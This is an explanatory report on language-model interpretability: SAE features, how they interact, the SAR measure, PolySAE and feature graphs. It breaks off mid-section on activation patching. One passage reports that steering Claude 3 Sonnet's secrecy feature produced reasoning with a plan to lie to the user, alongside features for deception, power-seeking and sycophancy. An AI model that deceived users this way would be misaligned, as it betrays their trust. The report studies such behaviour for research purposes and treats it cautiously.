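# Feature interactions in language models: why lists of features can miss how behaviour is produced, and how relational explanations are built and tested

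## What a feature is, and what a list of features leaves out

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain that arithmetic in terms a person can follow. One common kind of explanation lists the concepts, called features, that are active inside the model while it processes a prompt. A list that includes "harm" and "chemistry" shows some of the information available to the model, but not how the model uses that information to produce a reply. Sometimes the reply depends on how the features combine, so two prompts with the same active features can get different replies.

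### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The numbers inside the model at any point are called its activations.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the architecture in a way that suits this kind of research. At each token position, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. It starts as the token's vector, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Layers affect one another through this stream, which does no processing itself.

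Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads, and a head takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. A head computes which tokens to read from separately from what to copy. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. Each MLP layer has thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the layer adds the outcome to the stream. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

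### From neurons to features

Researchers repeatedly found neurons that responded to several unrelated things, which they called polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation in which a feature is a direction in the space of activations and need not line up with any one neuron. If "harm" has direction d₁ and "chemistry" has direction d₂, a text with harm at strength 2 and chemistry at strength 1 contributes 2d₁ + d₂ to the activations. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

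The 2022 paper demonstrated this in very small networks. One had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, in directions that were no longer at right angles, and the ReLU filtered out much of the resulting interference.

If features overlap in this way, somebody has to separate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. For an activation x, the SAE computes an approximation

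x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero or positive. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x̂, and also penalises the total strength of the features, so that most strengths come out at zero. The three dictionaries in the study had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to a third of the variance, in other words, stayed outside the dictionary.

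An SAE describes the state of the model at one place. It does not show how an MLP layer turned earlier features into later ones. A transcoder addresses this: it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to imitate the layer's output, again through a few features at a time, so that a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature feeds another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. When they put these features in place of the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases. (They had left out tokens the original predicted with high confidence.)

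Researchers have recently begun to dispute whether learned dictionaries are needed. Templeton and colleagues had reported that random SAE features were easier to interpret than random neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found less clear-cut results. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them, about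 twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

The dispute is about which units to list, but the relations between units remain a problem whichever are chosen. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which sides with Cammarata, distinguishes a neuron's few roles partly by which other components it interacts with. Below, "feature" means a direction from a learned dictionary unless otherwise stated.

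### Removing and amplifying a feature

Researchers label features mostly by reading the texts that activate them, which establishes a correlation. To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, they intervene on it. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activations, and steering adds to it or scales it.

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to errors in computer code. When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at three times its normal maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they gave the model faulty code and set the feature to a large negative value, it predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

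Interventions also show that a feature's activation strength can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. The same study gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated every active feature in turn. The features with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. By activation strength, the Lakers feature ranked 70th and the California feature 97th. Just three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A quick linear estimate of each feature's effect, called attribution, picked out eight of the ten. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is enough to show that the most active features are not always the most important.

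In this report, a feature list gives the active features and their strengths. A better list ranks them by tested effect. Neither kind shows how the features affect one another. An explanation that shows this is called a relational explanation.

### Joint effects, routing and order

Suppose one person asks an AI assistant, "How do I stop these cleaning chemicals from harming my cat?" and another asks, "How do I harm my neighbour's cat with these cleaning chemicals?" Suppose also that a dictionary finds the same three features in both requests, "harm", "chemistry" and "question", at the same strengths. A good assistant answers the first person and refuses the second, but the list of features cannot account for this difference because it is the same for both requests.

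A list of features omits, among other things, any joint effect that is not the sum of the features' separate effects. For example, a neuron that pushes the model towards refusal might compute ReLU(harm + chemistry − 1.5), where each feature has strength 1 when present. The neuron outputs 0 when only one feature is present and 0.5 when both are. The separate effects add up to 0, so the whole 0.5 is interaction, the part of the joint effect beyond that sum.

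Ablating features one at a time still does not show how they interact. Removing the harm feature eliminates the full 0.5, and so does removing the chemistry feature, so adding the two results gives twice the effect that exists. If either feature alone were enough to trigger the full push towards refusal, removing just one would change nothing, so each would appear to have no effect, although removing both would end the refusal.

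A list of features also leaves out routing, which is how information from one token reaches another. The questions "Will the acid harm the dye?" and "Will the dye harm the acid?" contain the same words, so any list that pools word-level features over the sentence is the same for both. Their answers differ because the model has to connect "acid" with the thing that does the damage in the first question and with the thing that is damaged in the second. Attention heads make such connections. Recording the position at which each feature was active would help a little, but would not show which position's information the model used.

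Ameisen and colleagues traced a real case of this kind in their 18-layer model, which had to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, with the N already given. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated a feature for writing that word's initial in its proper place, and together these produced "DAG". Suppressing the features for one word weakened the features for its initial. An unordered list of the three words would be equally consistent with "GAD".

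A list of features also leaves out which features trigger which others. Suppose a request names two chemicals without mentioning any danger. The chemistry feature becomes active and causes a later layer to activate the harm feature. In another request, the chemistry feature is also active, but the word "harm" appears in the text and activates the harm feature directly. Both requests produce the same list, but ablating the chemistry feature turns off the harm feature only in the first, so predicting the effect of the ablation requires knowing what activated the harm feature.

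Both arrangements occur. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model that used parallel paths to answer which sport Michael Jordan plays. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features strongly affected the answer "basketball" but affected the other set of features much less.

Addition, by contrast, requires an intermediate step, because a feature that reads the two numbers directly cannot detect only a sum such as 5. The input to a feature, before the nonlinear function, is a weighted sum, so the contributions of the two numbers add. To detect 5, the feature would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two inputs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter pair must also be positive, and the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

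In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found such steps for 36 + 59. One path worked out the final digit while others estimated the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 didn't fit this pattern, because the model answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict.

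A defender of lists could reasonably reply that a relation can itself become an entry. A sufficiently large dictionary might contain a feature for "request to harm an animal with chemicals", and then the two requests about the cat would have different lists. Larger dictionaries do contain more specific features. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest.

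The reply has limits, because a thousand features form almost half a million pairs, and no dictionary will have an entry for every combination. The same study found that whether a concept got its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training text. By its estimate, a dictionary must have around a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Requests that combine familiar topics in unusual ways are therefore the most likely to lack an entry. Even when the combined feature exists, the list does not show what made it active.

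### What the Claude 3 Sonnet study warned about

The 2024 study attracted attention largely for its safety-relevant features. The dictionaries contained features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), biological weapons and security holes in code. Steering with many of these features changed the model's behaviour. When a secrecy feature was set to five times its maximum observed activation, Claude's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user.

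Claude 3 Sonnet is long out of date, and the study is now mainly of historical interest, but its caveats still apply. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. When they asked the model about itself, features related to dangerous AI became active, but they pointed out that this need not indicate bad intentions, since a model might use the same feature to explain that its training had made it harmless. Steering does not settle the question either, because holding a feature at many times its normal maximum shows what it can cause at that strength, and the model may never do the same in ordinary use.

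To study refusal, Templeton and colleagues asked the model how to make methamphetamine and looked for the features that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply. The top contributor was a general harm feature that also responded to text about violence, credit-card theft and abuse. This attribution result is more informative than knowing only that the feature was active, but it does not show what activated the feature or which steps led from there to the refusal. The researchers wrote that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits these features take part in, which are the sets of parts and connections that carry out a task. They also said that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety.

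The following year, Ameisen and colleagues studied the circuits using attribution graphs, which show the connections between features on a single prompt. Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a substantial, though partial, shift from the long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

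### Why a good list may be enough

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. If a feature reliably becomes active on dangerous requests, and ablating it changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, a monitoring team may not need to know the full path from the feature to the behaviour.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out single neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

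Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related case for SAEs, which they think excel at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. They concede that simple methods have beaten SAEs in large comparisons when the concept is known beforehand, as when detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. For finding new concepts, a list of features is what researchers want, and they can study the connections after they find a feature worth investigating.

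A causally tested list should therefore work well when features contribute more or less independently, or when the user only wants to flag a topic or push behaviour in one direction. It is less reliable when several features change at once, or when a prompt combines familiar features in a new way. Users cannot tell from the list alone which situation they are in.

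## Measuring how much of a behaviour depends on feature interactions

Researchers can test what a feature list misses by removing many combinations of features and checking whether the features' separate effects predict the results. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, based a measure on this check, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). It is the share of the variation in a model's response that the features' separate effects fail to explain. This share was usually a few per cent in simple tasks, such as choosing the right verb form, but more than half when the researchers steered a model with up to 16 features at once.

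### Removing features in random combinations

For a single prompt, the researchers take the 16 features that activate most strongly at one layer and one token. They select a random subset to keep, with each feature equally likely to be kept or removed, and subtract the contributions of the removed features from the activation. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reproduce, so keeping all 16 features gives the original activation.

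Next, Ma and colleagues run the remaining layers on the altered activation and record the response as a single number. For verb agreement, the number is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets. They try 384 on each prompt, using 256 to fit two formulas and the other 128 to test them.

The first formula contains only single effects:

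predicted response = a₀ + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a₁₆s₁₆

Here s₁ is 1 if the first feature stays and 0 if it goes, and a₁ is that feature's effect. The second formula adds a term for each of the 120 pairs, such as b₁,₂s₁s₂, which counts only when both features are present. The errors on the 128 test subsets then give three quantities:

SAR₁ = mean squared error of the single-effect formula ÷ variance of the response

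SAR₂ = mean squared error of the pairwise formula ÷ variance of the response

pairwise share = (SAR₁ − SAR₂) ÷ SAR₁

If SAR₁ is 0.05 and SAR₂ is 0.01, single effects explain 95% of the variation, and pairs explain four fifths of what remains.

An SAE writes an activation as a sum of features, but the features' effects on behaviour need not be additive, because later layers apply nonlinear functions. For example, the harm-and-chemistry neuron described earlier receives a sum of the two features but produces an output only when both are present.

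If the rest of the model computed only a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant, SAR₁ would be exactly zero. Ma and colleagues tested their procedure by replacing the later layers with such a sum. The largest median SAR₁ was about 0.00000000000016, which is zero apart from rounding error.

### Two small examples

Suppose there are just two features, and the response is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this rule AND. Under another rule, XOR, the response is 1 when exactly one of the two features is present. With random removal, all four subsets are equally likely, and the best single-effect formulas give these predictions:

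| Features kept | AND response | Prediction | XOR response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

For AND, every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the response is 3/16, so SAR₁ is 1/3. For XOR, the best the formula can do is predict the average every time. Its mean squared error then equals the variance, 1/4, so SAR₁ is 1. A pairwise formula fits both rules perfectly, so for both SAR₂ is 0 and the pairwise share is 1.

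SAR₁ is lower for AND than the first section might suggest. That section described the output of the harm-and-chemistry neuron, which follows an AND rule, as entirely due to interaction, yet under SAR₁, single effects account for two thirds of the variation. The results differ because the earlier calculation added each feature to a prompt that contained neither, while SAR averages over all subsets. Adding "harm" has no effect when "chemistry" is absent but the full effect when it is present, so on average it has half the full effect, which the single-effect formula can include. A low SAR₁ therefore does not rule out AND-like steps inside the model.

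SAR₁ does not show which kind of interaction is present either. If either feature alone is enough to produce the full response (an OR rule), SAR₁ is again 1/3. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls an interaction synergistic when the joint effect is greater than the sum of its parts and redundant when it is smaller. AND is synergistic and OR is redundant. The sign of the pair's coefficient in the second formula distinguishes them, but SAR squares the errors, which removes the sign.

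Ma and colleagues proved a general version of these calculations. For two features, take the response with both present, subtract the response with only the first and the response with only the second, and add the response with neither. This is the pair's interaction in the sense used earlier. Now average it over every combination of the other features and divide by four. The result is the pair's coefficient, c. A single feature's coefficient is half its average effect, and larger groups have coefficients of the same kind. With each feature kept half the time,

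SAR₁ = (sum of c² for groups of two or more features) ÷ (sum of c² for all groups, single features included)

In the AND example, the two single features and the pair each have a coefficient of 1/4, so the pair accounts for one third of the total. If a response needs three features at once, all seven coefficients are 1/8. Three belong to single features, three to pairs and one to the triple, so SAR₁ rises from 1/3 to 4/7, and SAR₂ is 1/7.

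The theorem applies to the best possible formula of each kind. It also leads to a limit on how often such a formula can put subsets in the wrong order. If the formula ranks two subsets the wrong way round, its estimate of the difference between them is off by at least the true difference. The ordering error, which weights each mistake by the square of the true difference, therefore cannot exceed the SAR.

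### Single effects explain most of the variation in simple tasks

Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours in three open models (Google's Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B). The models had to repeat a name, choose a verb form, choose a pronoun in a biography, complete a factual statement, compare numbers and identify an indirect object. For example, the correct indirect object after "Ann and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" is "Ann".

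At one fairly late layer in each model, the median SAR₁ over 1,000 prompts ranged from 0.015 for indirect objects in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama, so single effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variation. The share of the remainder explained by pairs varied more. It was 83% for factual statements in Mistral but only 28% for number comparison in Gemma.

The researchers also measured rank fidelity, which is 1 when a formula puts the test subsets in exactly the right order. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, it was 0.9782 with single effects and 0.9959 with pairs. They then used the formulas to pick the subset with the strongest response. On average, the chosen subset's response fell short of the true best by 2.7% of the response's range with single effects and 0.5% with pairs. Including pairs improved both results, but ignoring them would make little difference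 to a rough ranking.

The pairwise formula has 137 coefficients, compared with 17 for the formula without pairs, so it might predict better only because it has more of them. To check, the researchers replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples. The formula with pairs predicted the order of the test subsets better than the one with triples in all 18 combinations.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the late layers are so nearly linear that any division of the activation into 16 parts would work as well. They replaced the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures of them that added up to the same total (mathematically, rotations of the features' coordinates). The original features had a lower SAR₁ in all 18 combinations. For verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.0218, against 0.1196 for the mixtures. The difference was very small in two cases, number comparison in Mistral (0.0646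 against 0.0656) and indirect objects in Gemma (0.0213 against 0.0240).

So SAE features are generally better than random mixtures of those features for predicting joint effects. The comparison does not settle the dispute over dictionaries and neurons, because these mixtures are not neurons.

### How far the figures depend on the test

The low figures depend partly on the choice of layer. At the earliest layers tested in the three models, SAR₁ ranged from 0.11 to 0.32. It usually fell at later layers, but it also fell for the random mixtures, so part of the decline reflects how little computation remains. Llama did not follow this pattern closely, and in the name-repeating task its SAR₁ was 0.045 at layer 21 but 0.256 at layer 27.

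SAR₁ also depends on the size of the intervention. When the researchers subtracted only half of each removed contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine combinations, as expected for a smooth function, which is closer to linear over a short distance. Including more features raised SAR₁ for number comparison in a smaller Gemma model, from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20. A behaviour therefore has no single "true" SAR independent of the test used to measure it.

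The estimates are also not very precise. When the random subsets were redrawn, SAR₁ for a given prompt typically varied by about 14% and SAR₂ by about 18%, while rank fidelity varied by less than half a per cent. The finding that pairs help is much more certain than any particular figure for the pairwise share.

Butler and colleagues applied a similar method to attention heads. They switched off random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in accuracy in deep layers than in early ones. Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend for SAE features. The two studies removed different things and measured different responses, so their results do not conflict, but they are a reason not to assume that deep layers are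 always simpler.

The earlier study also offers some support for starting with pairs. Butler and colleagues removed random words from the input and found that when a group of words interacted strongly, most of the smaller groups formed by leaving out one word did too. But if a response depended on whether an odd number of three features were present, neither the effects of single features nor the interactions between pairs would reveal anything.

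### Single effects predict combined steering poorly

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They took 16 features and their strengths from an earlier study that steered Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They measured the model's accuracy under 1,024 combinations of these features, using half the combinations for fitting and half for testing. Each measurement used 1,400 questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects.

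Single-feature effects left 64% of the variation unexplained (SAR₁ was 0.6424). Adding pairwise effects reduced this to 39% (0.3891), raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790, and lowered the ordering error from 0.1444 to 0.0606. Anyone who tested these features one at a time and then combined the best of them would have only a rough idea of which combination worked best.

In the simple tasks, all 16 features were at the same layer, whereas the steering features came from 16 different layers, so earlier additions changed the activations that later ones acted on. Because of this difference, the results don't establish that steering itself makes features interact ten or twenty times as much as they do in the simple tasks.

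The measured response was also different. Suppose the right answer trails the leading wrong answer by 1.5 logits, and two features each raise its logit by 1. Neither feature alone changes the model's choice, but both together do, so accuracy follows an AND rule even though the effects on the logits add up. Some of the interaction in the steering experiment may come from this threshold, though it still matters to a user who cares about correct answers.

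The results also varied widely between subjects. In chemistry, adding pairs raised rank fidelity from 0.3170 to 0.7130. In engineering, single effects already did well, with a SAR₁ of 0.2238, and adding pairs made little difference to the ranking. In law, adding pairs made the predictions worse, raising the unexplained share from 0.7685 to 0.9275. The share also rose, by smaller amounts, in economics, mathematics, physics and psychology. The pairwise formula probably fitted noise in these cases, since each subject had only 100 questions and the formula had 137 coefficients fitted to 512 combinations.

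Steering vectors, which are directions that push a model's output towards a trait such as brevity, can work poorly in combination. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that every method tested expressed the desired traits less strongly as the number of traits grew. With four traits, most methods had no effect or pushed the wrong way. *ORBIT* (2026) identifies overlap between the vectors as one likely cause. At one layer, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine −0.45), while those for "casual" and "empathetic" pointed partly the same way (0.46). Adding such vectors can cancel a trait or overdo it.

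This kind of overlap is a practical problem, but it doesn't necessarily involve interaction. If the "concise" vector always lowers expertise by the same amount, a formula that only adds up the vectors' individual effects can predict the loss. To demonstrate an interaction, researchers have to measure each vector's effect on every trait and show that the combined effect differs from the sum of the individual effects. The steering experiment on MMLU-Pro did this for accuracy.

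### What SAR leaves untested

None of the six simple behaviours has much to do with safety. Refusing a request may depend on who would be harmed, whether the danger is real and what the user has already said, whereas choosing a verb form may depend on a few features that independently favour "is" or "are". The same procedure could help to show whether single effects explain 95% of the variation in refusals or half of it, which is still an open question.

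The procedure would first need extending. In the simple tasks, all 16 features are at the same layer and token, so they cannot trigger one another, and the test does not compare information from different tokens. It therefore measures joint effects but provides little information about routing or order, which a feature list also omits. If a request mentions a chemical in one sentence and a victim in the next, an attention head may be the first place where the relevant features are combined. Removing features at only one of the two tokens would not reveal an interaction between features at different tokens.

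A SAR value also does not explain how features interact. The pairwise formula can point to a pair worth studying, and removing the two features separately and together can then help test a proposed connection. But the formula treats the two features symmetrically and does not identify the neuron or head that combines them.

### Products of features inside the dictionary

One response to interactions is to build them into the dictionary itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed the SAE's decoder, the part that rebuilds the activation, so that it multiplies features as well as adding them:

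x̂ = b + (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) + λ₂(f₁f₂p₁,₂ + …) + λ₃(f₁f₂f₃q₁,₂,₃ + …)

The first bracket is the ordinary SAE. The second gives each pair of features its own direction, p, which contributes only when both features are active. The third does the same for triples. The learned λs set the overall weight of the pairs and triples. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn separately, so PolySAE builds all the pair directions from a small shared set. In the version for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, this added about 3% to the size of the SAE.

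The main example in the PolySAE paper is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature, but then the dictionary does not show how the concept relates to "coffee" and "star". Or it can add the features for "coffee" and "star", but the sum may not point in the direction the model uses for the company. PolySAE can keep the two simple features and add a third direction when they occur together.

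This lets PolySAE distinguish a real combination from mere co-occurrence, as Koromilas and colleagues say, but only in some cases. If "coffee" and "star" were active at the same strengths on a token about a film star's coffee, PolySAE would add the same extra direction, because its decoder receives only the strengths.

The researchers trained PolySAEs on four small models and compared them with three types of ordinary SAE. The reconstruction error was about the same, as was the language model's performance when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. But single PolySAE features were better at classifying texts, for example by topic or language. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8% higher on average. The products therefore seem to help the dictionary divide information among its features. However, the similar reconstruction error gives no sign that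 ordinary SAEs were missing a large part of the activation because they lacked products.

The learned interaction weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the paired features occurred together, so the pairs did not simply reflect co-occurrence. For an ordinary SAE, the researchers used the covariance of the features' strengths instead, and its correlation with co-occurrence was 0.82. This comparison is limited evidence, because covariance itself measures how features occur together, and random weights would also have a correlation near zero. A more informative test had GPT-4o-mini rate how well 70,000 of the pairs matched the concept that their two features implied. About 12% scored above 0.9. Besides "coffee" and "star", good examples included "surgery" with "transgender", for gender reassignment surgery, and "Canada" with "oil", for the Keystone pipeline.

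PolySAE and SAR deal with different kinds of interaction. A product in PolySAE's decoder describes the activation at one layer, where the combination may already have its own direction. Later layers might then use that direction linearly or ignore it. SAR measures what happens after that layer. If "harm" and "chemistry" add exactly in the activation and a later neuron responds only when both are present, PolySAE can represent the activation without a product, but SAR₁ is above zero.

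Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to the second kind of interaction. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. They found almost no relation between how well an SAE reproduced the activation on a prompt and how well single effects predicted whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the response. SAR₁ was a better guide, as its correlations with the rate of wrong predictions ranged from 0.27 to 0.43. This is partly expected because both come from the errors of the same formula.

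Koromilas and colleagues did test whether their features affect behaviour. For each of 27 combined concepts, they steered GPT-2 Small with the directions of the two features and checked how highly it ranked the target word. Given a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, the model continued with "Keystone XL" when steered with PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", and with "Trans Mountain pipeline" when steered with an ordinary SAE's. PolySAE's directions worked better on average for 21 of the 27 concepts.

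But the researchers added only the two single-feature directions, d₁ + d₂, and left out the pair's own direction. The experiment shows that training with products yields better single features for steering. Testing whether the model uses the products themselves would require a different intervention, such as removing the pair's direction while keeping both features and measuring how the response changes.

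## Graphs of co-occurring features and circuits of causal parts

Researchers draw graphs of how features or other model parts relate, with the parts as nodes and their relations as edges. Two graphs of the same features can mean different things, depending on what the edges represent. In an association graph, an edge means that two features tend to be active together or point in similar directions. In a circuit, an edge means that one part affects another, and researchers measure or estimate this effect by changing activations.

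### Association graphs

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied about 16,000 SAE features at one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They ran the model on text from 50,000 documents, divided it into blocks of 256 tokens and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block. Common features share many blocks by chance, so the raw counts can mislead. One adjusted measure is the Jaccard similarity:

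J = blocks with both features ÷ blocks with at least one of them

Another is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) ÷ √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, n₁₀ the number with only the first, and n₀₁ the number with only the second. The first feature is present in a₁ blocks and absent from a₀, and the second is present in b₁ and absent from b₀.

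Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and are active together in 50. Then J is 0.33 and φ is 0.44. Two unrelated features that are each active in 900 blocks would share about 810 by chance, so J would be 0.82 but φ would be 0.

Li and colleagues used such scores to sort the features into groups. With two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

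The edges can also come from geometry, which requires no text. The cosine between two features' directions is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Li and colleagues found that groups based on co-occurrence matched groups based on direction 954 standard deviations better than chance. With so many features, even a modest match could produce a figure this large, so the result rules out coincidence but doesn't show that the match is close.

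*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) describes a different kind of graph. Each feature has its own graph, whose nodes are the tokens that often appear near the feature's strongest activations. Grouping features with similar graphs found families, such as code templates and punctuation patterns, that grouping features by direction missed.

Association graphs can organise a long list of features. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) filtered a large dictionary down to the features specific to biology, using history and geology textbooks for contrast, and linked those that occurred together in a biology textbook. The graph reproduced much of the book's division into chapters and showed which concepts connected neighbouring topics. The match with the chapters is partly a result of the method, since the researchers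 had used chapter statistics to choose which features to keep.

Winnicki and colleagues also built a graph of the same features in which each edge runs through a transcoder from a feature at one layer to a feature at the next. The co-occurrence graph can show what tends to appear alongside osmosis, for example, throughout the book. The edges of the transcoder graph combine the transcoder's weights with the activity on a single sentence, so they are more specific hypotheses about which earlier features support which later ones in that sentence. An intervention could then test these hypotheses.

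### Why an association edge does not show influence

Suppose the "chemistry" and "harm" features often occur in the same blocks. Chemistry may activate harm, or the word "poison" may activate both separately. The phi coefficient is the same in either case, and because it is symmetric, it can't show the direction of an edge. Within a block of 256 tokens, the features may even be active 200 tokens apart with no attention head carrying information between them. A feature that suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time, so strong influence can look like a lack of association.

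*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that features may be active together either because they jointly represent one thing or because two separate concepts often appear together in the data. Features that are active almost everywhere also dominate the raw co-occurrence counts.

Graphs based on the geometric similarity of features can also miss causal links. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied sets of three features in the small model Pythia-160M: one in the residual stream before an MLP layer, one in the layer's output and one in the stream afterwards. They removed the middle feature and called the effect strong if the last one changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases, neither earlier feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or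 more with the last one. A graph that linked only features above that threshold would have missed these cases.

Strong effects were still more common when the features were aligned. When the middle and last features had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of the effects were strong, compared with 14.5% overall. In Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 most promising candidates, the share of strong cases below the threshold was lower, at 53.6%. These tests removed only the middle feature, so they show that the middle feature mattered but not that its effect depended on the first feature.

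Close alignment also doesn't guarantee that a feature activates when it should. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that in 2 of 22 cases, features in an otherwise good SAE had cosines above 0.9999 with the intended direction but never became active when the intended feature was presented on its own.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared two ways of choosing SAE features to remove from a model. Both started from a direction that a simple classifier had learned to read from the model's activations. Removing the direction itself changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of test statements. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with it changed behaviour on 6.8%, while removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and a large estimated effect on the output changed it on 12.1%. Removing random features changed it on 0.7%.

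Association may still be a good way to find candidates. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) studied models trained on biological cell data and found that 91–95% of the features affected by interventions also appeared as targets in a co-activation graph. The two graphs shared no starting features, so they match on which features are downstream, not on individual edges. The interventions added the direction, size and sign of each effect.

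### Patching and the indirect-object circuit

Activation patching is the standard way to test for influence. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then repeat the first run with one activation replaced by its value from the second. If the output changes, that activation carried information the model used.

The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, identifies an indirect object. One of the SAR experiments used the same task. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's. For the second prompt, the researchers used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer.

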